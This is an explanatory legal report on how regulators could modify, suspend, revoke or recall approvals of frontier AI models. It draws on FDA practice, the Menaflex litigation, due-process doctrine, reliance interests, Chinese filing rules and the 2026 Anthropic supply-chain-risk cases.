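# How regulators can revise or revoke the approval of an AI model when new evidence of risk appears

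## What a model approval is and what taking it back involves

An approval is official permission that a company needs to sell, use or deploy a product. Licences, clearances, certificates and permits all count. Governments have required approvals for drugs, medical devices and aircraft for decades, and some lawmakers and researchers want to require them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

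A regulator decides whether to approve an AI model using the evidence available that day, but new evidence keeps arriving for as long as people use the model. Someone may find a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. (Safeguards are measures developers use to stop dangerous use, such as filters and training the model to refuse certain requests.) A capability that nobody tested for may turn up, an accident may expose a weakness, or the model may become so cheap to run that almost anyone can afford a misuse once limited to rich organisations. The model may also change. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, warns compliance officers that a retrained model, or an old one with a new tool attached, can cross a threshold that nobody had in mind when the developer filed its papers.

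Drug regulation is the usual comparison for AI model approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) base what they call approval regulation on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under this approach, the regulator requires a firm to test a product before release and uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. After approval, the FDA can order further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label and, in the end, remove the drug from the market, which makes the original approval "reversible at least in fact".

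The FDA also has a fair idea of where to look for harm. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, a risk so familiar that researchers have a set of measurements and statistics for it. They see nothing comparable for frontier AI, where the possible harms are deeply uncertain and it is hard even to say what the regulated product is. A drug, by contrast, is the same molecule from the first trial to the last prescription. If they are right, the first approval of an AI model would be based on weaker evidence than the approval of a drug, and it would be more important for the regulator to be able to revisit it.

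### From a new condition to a recall

An agency that receives bad news about a model has more choices than keeping the approval or cancelling it. It can modify the approval, which means changing its conditions. It can suspend it, which stops it for a time, or revoke it, which ends it. Suppose that an agency approved a coding model for general sale and that, four months later, researchers publish a jailbreak that makes the model write working attack software. From mildest to most severe, the agency could respond in these ways:

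| Response | What the agency orders | Who still has the model |
|---|---|---|
| Added condition | The developer must screen requests for attack code and report what it blocks | Nearly everyone |
| Restriction to some users | The developer may serve only security firms that the agency has vetted | The vetted firms |
| Suspension | The developer must switch the model off until it has fixed the fault and repeated the tests | Nobody, for now |
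| Revocation | The permission ends, and the developer must apply afresh if it wants another | Nobody, except customers who hold their own copies |
| Recall | The developer must also retrieve or delete the copies that customers hold | Nobody, if the recall succeeds |

A withdrawal usually means stopping further supply of a product, while a recall also means trying to retrieve what customers already have. In US drug law, however, "withdrawal of approval" means revocation.

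Real cases do not always fit a single row of the table. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, then released the model broadly on 9 July after more testing, according to Hogue-Spears. That was a restriction, although there was no approval to modify. Also in June, a Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, could not tell which users were foreign, so the order became a full suspension. The severity of an order can depend on what the developer is technically able to do.

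### Hosted models and released weights

The effect of a revocation or recall depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or contracts for, and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can cut them all off. But once a developer offers a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) for download, copies run on machines outside its control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks. An agency can still forbid companies in its territory to sell services built on the model, and it can try to stop the developer from publishing the next version, but neither step removes the copies already downloaded.

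Models that run on phones fall somewhere in between. According to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree, China's internet regulator announced in July 2026 that seven AI services that run on the phone itself, including Apple's and Samsung's, had cleared its filing process. Millions of people may carry copies of such a model, but the phone's maker can usually replace it with a software update, so a recall looks feasible, at least for phones that go online and accept the update.

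### Power, process and reliance

Any attempt to take back an approval, for a knee implant as much as for a chatbot, raises three questions.

Reconsideration authority is an agency's legal power to reopen and change a decision it has already made. An agency may not have this power. Some statutes specify when an agency may revoke a permission. Others specify only how to grant one, and courts then have to decide whether the power to grant includes a power to revoke, and for how long.

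In the United States, the procedure for revoking an approval starts with due process, the constitutional requirement of fair procedure. This usually means notice and a hearing, either before the government takes away a protected interest or soon after. If an agency thinks the danger is too urgent to wait for a full hearing, it may, if the law allows, issue an emergency order that takes effect before one. A court may later review whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave adequate reasons, which is called arbitrary-and-capricious review. An agency that has changed its mind should therefore be ready to explain what changed.

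Revoking an approval can harm those who relied on it. A reliance interest is whatever people have invested or arranged on the understanding that an approval would last. The developer has one, and so does a hospital or software company that built its own product on the model. Businesses can avoid some of this loss. Hogue-Spears advises firms that run on frontier models to keep a second provider ready, test the switch in advance and include a right to early notice in their contracts. The law firm HSF Kramer likewise tells businesses to review their vendor contracts and contingency plans. Still, reliance and evidence both tend to grow with time, so by the time a regulator knows enough to act with confidence, more people depend on the product.

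### Which governments approve models in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get permission before deploying a frontier model. China comes close to requiring it for services open to the public.

The Chinese system rests on a regulation in force since 15 August 2023, available in English as Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". This phrase is evidently read broadly, since phone assistants have gone through the process. Models that a company keeps for research or internal use are not covered. A provider that runs its own model completes a filing, while an app that calls another company's filed model registers with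 a local office. Filing typically takes two to five months, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* estimates. Hogue-Spears counts 346 filed services in April 2025. The total was 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and 988 by the end of June, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide for companies entering the Chinese market.

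For public services, the Chinese filing meets the definition of an approval, although on paper it is something less. Article 23 of the regulation treats administrative licences separately and requires providers to obtain those as well wherever another law demands them. In practice, a provider must have its filing accepted before it opens to the public. When a government ministry's water-resources model got through in August 2026, the state newspaper China Daily ran the headline *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026). The regulator may take down public services that have not filed, and app stores must check compliance before they list a product, according to the China chapter of Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple now has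 a page where developers declare their compliance for mainland China. A national campaign that began in April 2026 acted against more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase. Missing filings were among its targets, but that total, given by Merits & Tree, also covers other faults, such as missing labels on AI-generated content.

China's registration system has two large gaps as a way to approve frontier models. First, ChinaTalk describes it as built to monitor AI's effect on public discourse and social stability, and Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing would need new standards, though no new legal theory, to make it test for dangerous capabilities. Second, ChinaTalk finds that the registry generally doesn't show later versions of a model. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has a single entry covering both its V3 and R1 models, so a new model can run under the approval given to its predecessor.

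Article 21 gives the Chinese authorities only a limited power to take back a clearance, because it applies to providers that have broken the rules. The authorities can warn a provider, order it to correct the violation and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. The article does not clearly cover a model that turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought even though its provider broke no rule, but other Chinese laws may.

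In October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed a second approval, which would apply to the export of the model itself. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster for the large-model thresholds: training that used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the world's top ten. Exporters had to register some transfers from 16 October, before any rules were final, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft excludes foreign customers who use a model through an app or website, and technology that is already public. The second exclusion is sensible because no ministry could recall the public copies. New open-source releases would receive licences automatically,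 according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), so regulators would make very little judgment that they could later revise. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November.

It is less clear whether the US government approves models at all. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. According to HSF Kramer, the order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 that month, a White House official said that no permission was "required or granted". But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

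Both descriptions can be true. No law requires a developer to wait for the government's agreement, but a developer that fears an export-control order has good reason to wait. If this is an approval, it is an informal one, with no published criteria or written conditions. The government then has nothing to revoke and must use another power, as it did with export controls in June. The developer also has no recorded decision to hold the government to.

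State laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Penalties run up to $1 million, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Merits & Tree. ARI objects that such framework laws do not guarantee that a framework is any good. A developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it to the letter. A state may well learn from incident reports that a model is more dangerous than it seemed, but SB 53 creates no approval that California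 could reopen.

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems in high-risk uses to undergo a check, known as a conformity assessment, before they enter the market. According to Mills, a July 2026 change to the law postponed the deadlines for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. General-purpose models need no prior approval, but the European Commission can restrict them or order them off the market, so the first official decision on whether such a model may be available in the EU could be an order to withdraw it.

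## The Menaflex knee implant: when an agency may reopen its own decision

The Menaflex case showed the limits of the FDA's authority to reconsider its own decisions. Menaflex is a crescent of mesh made from cattle collagen, which surgeons placed in the knee after cutting away torn meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint. The agency cleared the device in 2008, later decided that the clearance was a mistake, and rescinded it in 2011. An appeals court ruled against the agency in 2014 without needing to decide whether the implant worked.

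### The clearance and the rescission

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A Class III device needs premarket approval, which generally requires extensive clinical research. A company can avoid premarket approval by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already in Class I or II, and the FDA then puts the new device in the same class. According to the Supreme Court, an equivalence review takes roughly 20 hours of work and a premarket approval roughly 1,200.

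ReGen Biologics, the New Jersey company behind Menaflex, applied for premarket approval in 2004, then switched to the equivalence route. Wilkins (2013), the trial judge in *ReGen Biologics, Inc. v. Sebelius et al*, recounted what happened next. The FDA turned the device down in 2006 and 2007. In December 2007, both New Jersey senators and two of the state's representatives wrote to the agency on ReGen's behalf, and according to an FDA timeline, company officials met the agency's commissioner the following month. ReGen applied a third time in July 2008, and the staff again recommended refusal. Daniel Schultz, who ran the FDA's device centre, instead called in a panel of outside experts. They had one week to prepare instead of the usual three to five, and ReGen kept the FDA's own reviewers from speaking at the meeting. The panel judged Menaflex to be as safe and effective as the surgical meshes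 that ReGen had compared it with. Schultz cleared the device on 18 December 2008.

In March 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that lobbying had driven the decision, and members of Congress began asking questions. The FDA opened an internal inquiry in late April, the month ReGen first shipped the device. The FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009) found "multiple departures from processes, procedures, and practices". The head of the FDA's legislative office described the pressure from Congress as the most extreme he had seen. The investigators did not conclude that this pressure had corrupted the FDA's review of the device, but they recommended a new scientific evaluation.

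The new review team found that Menaflex was not comparable to the older meshes. Menaflex replaced tissue that the surgeon had removed, while the older products reinforced tissue that was still there, and the FDA had cleared none of them for the meniscus. A second expert panel thought the device was generally safe but had some doubts about whether it helped. In October 2010, the FDA told ReGen that it intended to rescind the clearance and offered a hearing, which ReGen declined. The FDA issued the order on 30 March 2011, and ReGen filed for bankruptcy nine days later. Its successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, continued the lawsuit.

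### Why the FDA lost

Congress had allowed the FDA to move a device from one class to another "based on new information respecting a device", but only by regulation, which meant publishing a proposal and inviting public comment. The FDA skipped this procedure and relied instead on inherent authority, the idea that an agency with the power to make a decision can also revisit it. Wilkins accepted the argument, largely because he thought misconduct had tainted the original clearance. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed his decision by two votes to one.

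Kavanaugh (2014), writing for the majority in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell*, agreed that agencies usually have some inherent power to revisit their decisions if they do so in a timely way. But courts infer that power from what Congress probably intended, so they have no reason to infer it where Congress has provided a way to fix the mistake. The FDA replied that withdrawing a finding of equivalence was different from reclassifying a device. Kavanaugh saw little practical difference, because a device that loses its equivalence automatically drops into Class III. The FDA had also conceded that it could have used the reclassification procedure. Kavanaugh reasoned that if the FDA could get the same result without public comment, the procedure would often go unused.

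The FDA argued as a fallback that misconduct had tainted the approval. An earlier case had left open whether an agency could revoke an approval because of fraud or something similar. Kavanaugh was unsure that any such exception existed and held that, if it did, it would require "some clear legal or ethical violation". He noted that members of Congress are allowed to press a constituent's case and that others had pressed the FDA to reverse itself. Neither the agency's leaders nor ReGen's executives had faced discipline.

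He said the ruling had limited practical effect because the FDA could still reclassify a device quickly and could sometimes skip public comment in urgent cases. By then ReGen had been bankrupt for more than three years.

### The dissent

Judge Pillard, dissenting from Kavanaugh's opinion, accepted that a procedure can displace inherent power if Congress meant it to be exclusive, but she did not think Congress had meant that here. The reclassification procedure applied when new information arrived, whereas the FDA said it had misjudged the original record. Its text mentioned the expert panels that help with full classifications but not equivalence findings. It also provided only for moves from a stricter class to a looser one until Congress amended it in 2012, after the Menaflex order. Pillard concluded that Congress had meant the slow reclassification procedure for devices classified through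 a similarly slow process, and had left the FDA free to correct quicker decisions quickly.

The FDA's past practice supported Pillard. The agency had rescinded about 50 equivalence findings and had never used the reclassification procedure to do it. It generally used that procedure for whole groups of products, such as a set of more than 100 surgical meshes. Pillard also answered that the FDA could concede the procedure was available without conceding that it was the only option.

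Her broadest objection was that the majority had made mistakes easy to make and hard to correct. The FDA makes equivalence findings quickly and without public comment, so they are prone to error. A device cleared this way can also become the comparison for the next device, so one error may lead to others. The same could happen with AI if a regulator approved new models because they resembled ones already approved.

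That objection is hard to answer, but her textual argument is weaker than it appears, because the FDA had read "new information" to include a fresh look at old information. On that reading, the reclassification procedure covered much of what the agency wanted to do.

### When an agency can rely on inherent power

Kavanaugh's rule has an earlier precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *CAB v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (1961). The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airline routes, had let Delta start new services while the Board was still considering a smaller airline's objections, and had announced that it reserved the right to decide them later. Five months after Delta began flying, the Board barred it from carrying passengers between ten pairs of cities unless the flights started at Atlanta or farther south. The Board held no hearing, although the statute required one before it changed a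 certificate already in effect. The Court ruled that the Board was "entirely a creature of Congress" and could not reserve a power that Congress had withheld. The Board could have held the hearing, delayed the certificate or issued a temporary one.

In 1984 the D.C. Circuit considered whether an agency could revoke an approval because of new evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had granted a waiver for Petrocoal, a cheap blend of methanol and petrol. Nearly two and a half years later it proposed to revoke the waiver, mainly because car manufacturers had produced data suggesting that the fuel raised emissions. Wilkey (1984), in *American Methyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held that the EPA had to use a separate section of the Clean Air Act, which let it ban fuels already on sale. That section required a cost-benefit analysis and formal findings of harm.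 Under the EPA's approach, the company would have had to prove again that its fuel deserved a waiver. Wilkey thought that few firms would invest in new fuels under that threat.

Petrocoal lost its waiver anyway. Car manufacturers had sued over the original approval in 1981, and in 1985 the same court held, in an opinion by Judge Wald, that the EPA had acted arbitrarily in granting the waiver. An outsider who sues in time can therefore get a court to overturn an approval that the agency has no power to revoke.

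If Congress has provided no other route, an agency may have inherent power to reconsider its decision, but only within a reasonable time. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit described that period as "weeks, not years". Wilkins found that courts had accepted eight months in a mining case and rejected reconsiderations begun after more than a year. Courts weigh the complexity of the decision, the holder's reliance on it, the agency's good faith and the harm that an uncorrected error would do. Wilkins measured the time up to the point when the agency told the holder that it was actively reconsidering. By that measure the FDA had taken about ten months over Menaflex, while Ivy put the figure at 22. Kavanaugh decided the case on other grounds and did not rule on the timing.

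The most important recent ruling comes from immigration law. Temporary Protected Status lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States for up to 18 months at a time, with extensions. In January 2025 the outgoing administration extended it for Venezuelans, and eleven days later the new Secretary of Homeland Security signed an order cancelling the extension. Wardlaw (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *National TPS Alliance v. Noem* that the Secretary had no power to cancel it, because Congress had specified how a country's designation ends and an agency's power to correct clerical errors did not cover a change of policy.

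Wardlaw contrasted this with *China Unicom v. FCC* (2024), in which the same court found that the Federal Communications Commission could revoke telecommunications certificates that had no end date, even though the statute did not mention revocation. A fixed term weighs against an implied power to revoke, because it suggests that Congress expected the permission to last until the term ran out.

This ruling may not stand. The U.S. government's *Gov. Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that the Secretary could reconsider erroneous extensions, especially before they took effect. In March, the Ninth Circuit (2026) refused to rehear the case, and the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Mullin v. National TPS Alliance* (2026) shows that the government petitioned the justices in July. In a related case that June, the justices held that courts may not hear non-constitutional challenges to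 decisions ending a country's protected status, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mullin v. Doe* (2026) explains. Because that holding concerns which claims a court may hear, other courts could still find Wardlaw's reasoning about inherent power persuasive, even if the holding undoes her judgment.

### Four reasons for reopening an approval

An agency's chances depend heavily on why it wants to reopen the decision, and inherent power fits best when the agency made an error at the start. Courts readily let agencies fix clerical errors but disagree about errors of judgement. Wardlaw would let agencies correct almost nothing beyond clerical errors, but other courts have allowed more. In 1963 the Supreme Court let the Interior Secretary cancel a lease that was invalid from the beginning. In 1990 a Washington trial court gave the FDA leeway to rescind a drug approval because the official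 who signed it had not known of facts that disqualified the applicant.

Fraud in the application gives an agency a stronger reason to reopen an approval, because the holder helped cause the mistake. A federal appeals court in New York accepted reconsideration on this ground in 1981, but the D.C. Circuit has never settled the question. Under Kavanaugh's strict test, a regulator could probably reopen the approval if the developer hid a failed safety test, but not if it merely lobbied hard.

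A decision that new evidence calls into question may have been sound when the agency made it. In the Petrocoal case, the EPA conceded that it could not revoke a waiver that had been correct on the record at the time. The agency then needs a continuing power to end the permission, which is different from a power to correct a past decision. Congress may grant that power, as it has for drugs, or a court may find it implied, as in *China Unicom*. New evidence is probably the ground that matters most for AI models, because it keeps arriving after release.

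An agency's claim to inherent power to reopen a decision is weakest when its policy has changed but the evidence has not. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the power to correct errors "may not be used as a guise for changing previous decisions" that officials have come to think unwise. An agency with new priorities has to use whatever procedure Congress has provided, and if there is none, it may have to ask Congress for one.

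### A dangerous capability found after 14 months

Suppose Congress passes a law letting an agency approve frontier models that meet a safety standard, and the law does not mention revocation. The agency approves a model in March 2027 with no end date. In May 2028, outside researchers show that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a capability the agency's tests had not covered.

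The agency could argue that the approval was a mistake. Fourteen months is late by the standards of the earlier cases, although the complexity of the subject and the possible harm would count in the agency's favour. It should notify the developer at once, because under Wilkins's method the delay stops counting on notification. Showing that there was an error would be harder. If the tests were reasonable by the standards of 2027, the approval was correct when the agency gave it. The agency would have a stronger case if its old test logs contained warning signs that the evaluators had missed.

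The agency should also ask for the developer's internal test results. If the company knew about the capability and concealed it, the agency could argue fraud, and a court would probably be more willing to excuse the delay. This argument would fail without evidence of concealment.

The agency's best argument is probably that the law gives it an implied power to revoke. The approval has no end date, and the lack of one helped the government in *China Unicom*. The agency could also cite *Haig v. Agee* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke a passport on national security grounds even though the statute did not mention revocation. In that case, the government gave its reasons and offered a prompt hearing afterwards, and the agency would be wise to do at least as much.

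The developer's lawyers would search the rest of the law for another way the agency could act. If one section let the agency ban dangerous models by regulation after public comment, the Petrocoal and Menaflex rulings would suggest that the agency had to use it. If approvals lasted two years, the lawyers would argue that the agency had to wait until the approval expired in March 2029. A fixed term guarantees a new review when it expires, but can make it harder for the agency to act before then.

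A condition in the original approval could help a regulator revoke it later. The EPA once granted another company a fuel waiver on the condition that it could revoke the waiver if certain new data came in, and Wilkey mentioned this without criticism. Under the Delta case, a condition cannot override a statute's hearing requirement. The example law doesn't require a hearing, so a condition would have a better chance of being upheld.

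The agency also has to be careful about its stated reasons. If its director had spent the spring of 2028 promising to get tough on that developer, the company would call the new finding a pretext, and courts look for bad faith, among other things. If the agency lost, the court would probably set the revocation aside. The developer could then sell the model again until the agency found another legal basis or Congress supplied one.

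## What the holder of an approval is owed: hearings, reasons and respect for reliance

An agency with clear power to revoke an approval can still lose in court because of how it used that power. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without due process, and a licence that its holder can lose only for good cause usually counts as property. The holder is therefore entitled to some kind of hearing. A test that the Supreme Court set out in 1976 mostly determines how formal the hearing must be and whether it must come before the agency acts.

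### The Mathews test

George Eldridge received federal disability benefits. In 1972 officials reviewed his medical records, told him in writing that they thought he had recovered, and invited him to reply. He disputed this by letter, but they stopped the payments. Eldridge argued that they should have given him an in-person hearing first.

The Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighed the private interest, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the likely value of adding more, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings. Losing disability benefits was less likely to leave Eldridge destitute than losing welfare, because eligibility did not depend on poverty. Doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence, and he could respond to them in writing. Hearings for everyone would have been expensive, and he could still have a full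 hearing later, with retroactive benefits if he won.

### When the government may act first

In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors ordered a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The company refused, and the city blocked deliveries to the warehouse. The company pointed out that the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy the food before holding a hearing. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove that the poultry had been unfit to eat.

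*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) set a limit on this approach. John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. After a post-race test found a drug in one of his horses, the racing authorities suspended his licence for 15 days. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, because it had a test result and had let him give his side informally. But New York set no deadline for the hearing and gave its racing board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide. The Court held the suspension unconstitutional because a trainer could serve all of it before anyone ruled on whether he deserved it.

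Unlike the poultry, a hosted AI model can be switched off at an agency's direction and later switched back on. That makes an early suspension easier to justify, but only if the agency decides promptly whether to lift it.

### Applying the test to a widely used model

Suppose again that researchers have discovered an approved model could help a novice make a nerve agent. The model runs on the developer's own servers, 30 million people use it, and the agency clearly has the power to suspend it.

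The developer has a large interest at stake because it could lose customers to competitors within weeks, and it probably could not recover the money if the suspension proved to be a mistake. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies act, lets courts set aside an agency's order but does not provide for money damages, and the government is generally immune from suits over discretionary regulatory decisions. The developer's loss would be harder to undo than Eldridge's, since he could have received back pay, and this is a reason to give the developer an early hearing.

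The model's users would also suffer, but they would probably have no right to their own hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move. A hospital that built its records system on the model would be in a similar position.

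The risk of error depends on the evidence. If government chemists have repeated the researchers' test, the agency can be fairly sure that the model produces the instructions. It may be less sure whether the instructions work, whether they add much to a published textbook, or whether the developer has already blocked the jailbreak. The developer knows some of these things better than the agency does. Sending it the test results and allowing two days for a written reply would take little effort and might prevent an embarrassing mistake.

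On the government's side, a nerve agent could kill a great many people, and a two-day delay might matter. The agency should also consider whether a milder order, such as requiring the developer to block most chemistry questions, would be enough for the time being. If it would, the case for shutting off the whole model without a hearing is much weaker.

In this example, the agency could probably suspend the model at once, give the developer its evidence the same day, hold a hearing within a week or two and rule soon afterwards. No court has set such a timetable for AI, but *Barchi* makes an open-ended suspension risky. If the researchers had instead found that the model gave poor tax advice, the agency would have little justification for suspending it before a hearing.

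Advance notice is more dangerous when the developer is about to release the model's weights, because the developer could publish them before the order arrived, and they could not then be recalled. Courts have accepted a similar argument for freezing the assets of suspected terrorist groups without warning, since the groups could otherwise move their money first.

### Section 558(c): a chance to comply

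The APA separately protects licence holders. Under section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code, an agency that wants to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence must first give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so. It must also give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying. The APA defines a licence to include an "approval", so the section would normally cover an approved AI model unless Congress provided otherwise.

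This procedure is sensible for many faults in a model. The agency sends the developer a working jailbreak, the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, and the agency tests it again. But a chance to comply helps less if the developer has broken no rule and the danger comes from the model's basic abilities. An approval that stated what the model must not be able to do would give both sides a definite standard to test against. The section does not mention modification, so an agency that only adds a condition may not need to follow this procedure.

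There are two exceptions. A holder that wilfully broke the rules gets no second chance, and many courts treat careless disregard of the rules as wilful. The agency may also skip the notice if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". This exception would probably cover the nerve-agent case, but the agency should explain why it could not wait, and it would still have to meet the constitutional requirement of due process.

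Section 558(c) also keeps an expiring licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applies on time. A two-year approval might therefore last three years if the agency were slow. An agency that wants the expiry date to force a new review has to finish the review by then.

### What an agency must say about reliance

An agency needs to give good reasons as well as a fair hearing. A court applying arbitrary-and-capricious review may expect those reasons to address how people relied on the old decision.

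The modern doctrine comes from *FCC v. Fox* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then stopped. The Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that it is better than the old one. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people relied heavily on the old policy. Revoking an AI model's approval could meet both conditions. The agency would then have to explain why the new evidence outweighed the tests the model had passed.

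In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the Department of Homeland Security's 2017 decision to end DACA. The programme let about 700,000 people whose families had brought them to the United States as children live and work there for renewable two-year periods. The department had argued that DACA was illegal. The Court held that the department should have considered how people had relied on the programme, for instance by enrolling in degree courses or starting businesses, and whether ending it more slowly would reduce the harm. The memo that created DACA said it conferred no substantive rights. The Court reasoned that this might weaken people's reliance but didn't excuse the department from considering it.

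A regulator would therefore have to find out who used the model and how revocation would affect them, even if it had printed "revocable at any time" on every approval. It might give hospitals 60 days to change supplier while cutting off everyone else at once, or explain why even 60 days would be too dangerous. In its reasons, the regulator would at least consider the interests of the hospitals that have no right to a hearing.

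Reliance seldom prevents an agency from changing its decision, though. In *Regents*, the Court stressed that the department could give other concerns more weight, and it sent the case back for the department to reconsider. Good evidence that a product could kill people would outweigh most commercial reliance, provided the agency had actually compared the two.

The Court also took a fairly narrow view of reliance in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). Companies selling flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes complained that the FDA had described the evidence it wanted and then rejected their applications for lacking something else. The justices unanimously found that the FDA's decisions were close enough to its earlier guidance, which had never promised that weaker studies would be enough. They did not decide whether it mattered that the agency had failed to read the companies' marketing plans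 after calling such plans critical. AI developers should be cautious about building a business on hints in a regulator's guidance, which are a weaker basis for reliance than a written approval.

### Compensation and free speech

When a regulator lawfully revokes an approval, the developer will rarely receive compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts have usually refused to treat a regulatory permit as property in this sense. In *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004), a company had fitted out a large trawler and obtained federal fishing permits before Congress effectively cancelled them. A federal appeals court held that the government owed the company nothing. A licence can therefore count as property for the right to a hearing without counting as property for compensation. Patents raise harder questions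 about compensation because the law treats them more like ordinary property.

Developers may also argue that restricting a model restricts speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people use it to write, but probably not its weights. It cites a 1990s case in which a federal trial court treated encryption software as speech and agreed that a licensing requirement restricted it. The appeals produced no binding precedent, and later courts have tended to consider how far a program performs a function and how far it communicates an idea.

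If a court treated a model as speech, an order keeping it from the public could be a prior restraint, which is a government block on speech in advance. Courts presume that most prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a licensing system for AI models, which they call an administrative prior restraint, if it has good procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case there. A similar rule for AI would burden the agency much more than the rule in *Barchi*, which let the state's own racing board hold the hearing.

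An order based on a model's ability to help make a nerve agent should be fairly easy to defend, but one that mentioned the political opinions of the model or its developer would not be.

### Anthropic and the supply-chain-risk label

In 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether it had acted lawfully. The cases concern government procurement rather than approval to sell a model to the public, but they deal with notice, retaliation and deference, which would be important in almost any dispute over revoking such an approval.

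Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

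Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, it challenged its designation under section 3252 of Title 10, which lets the Secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. It took its challenge under section 4713 of Title 41 directly to the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the other designation. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. MeriTalk reports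 that they also found Anthropic had not shown that its speech "has been chilled" during the case.

#### The California judgment

Judge Lin gave her final decision on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The label damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to be considered for federal work, and together these harms were enough to require due process.

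The Pentagon's mistake about the technology was central to the judge's application of the *Mathews* test. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested new versions, and the Pentagon decided when to install them. Anthropic could easily have corrected the error if it had seen the memo, and the Pentagon had shown no urgent need to act before giving it that chance.

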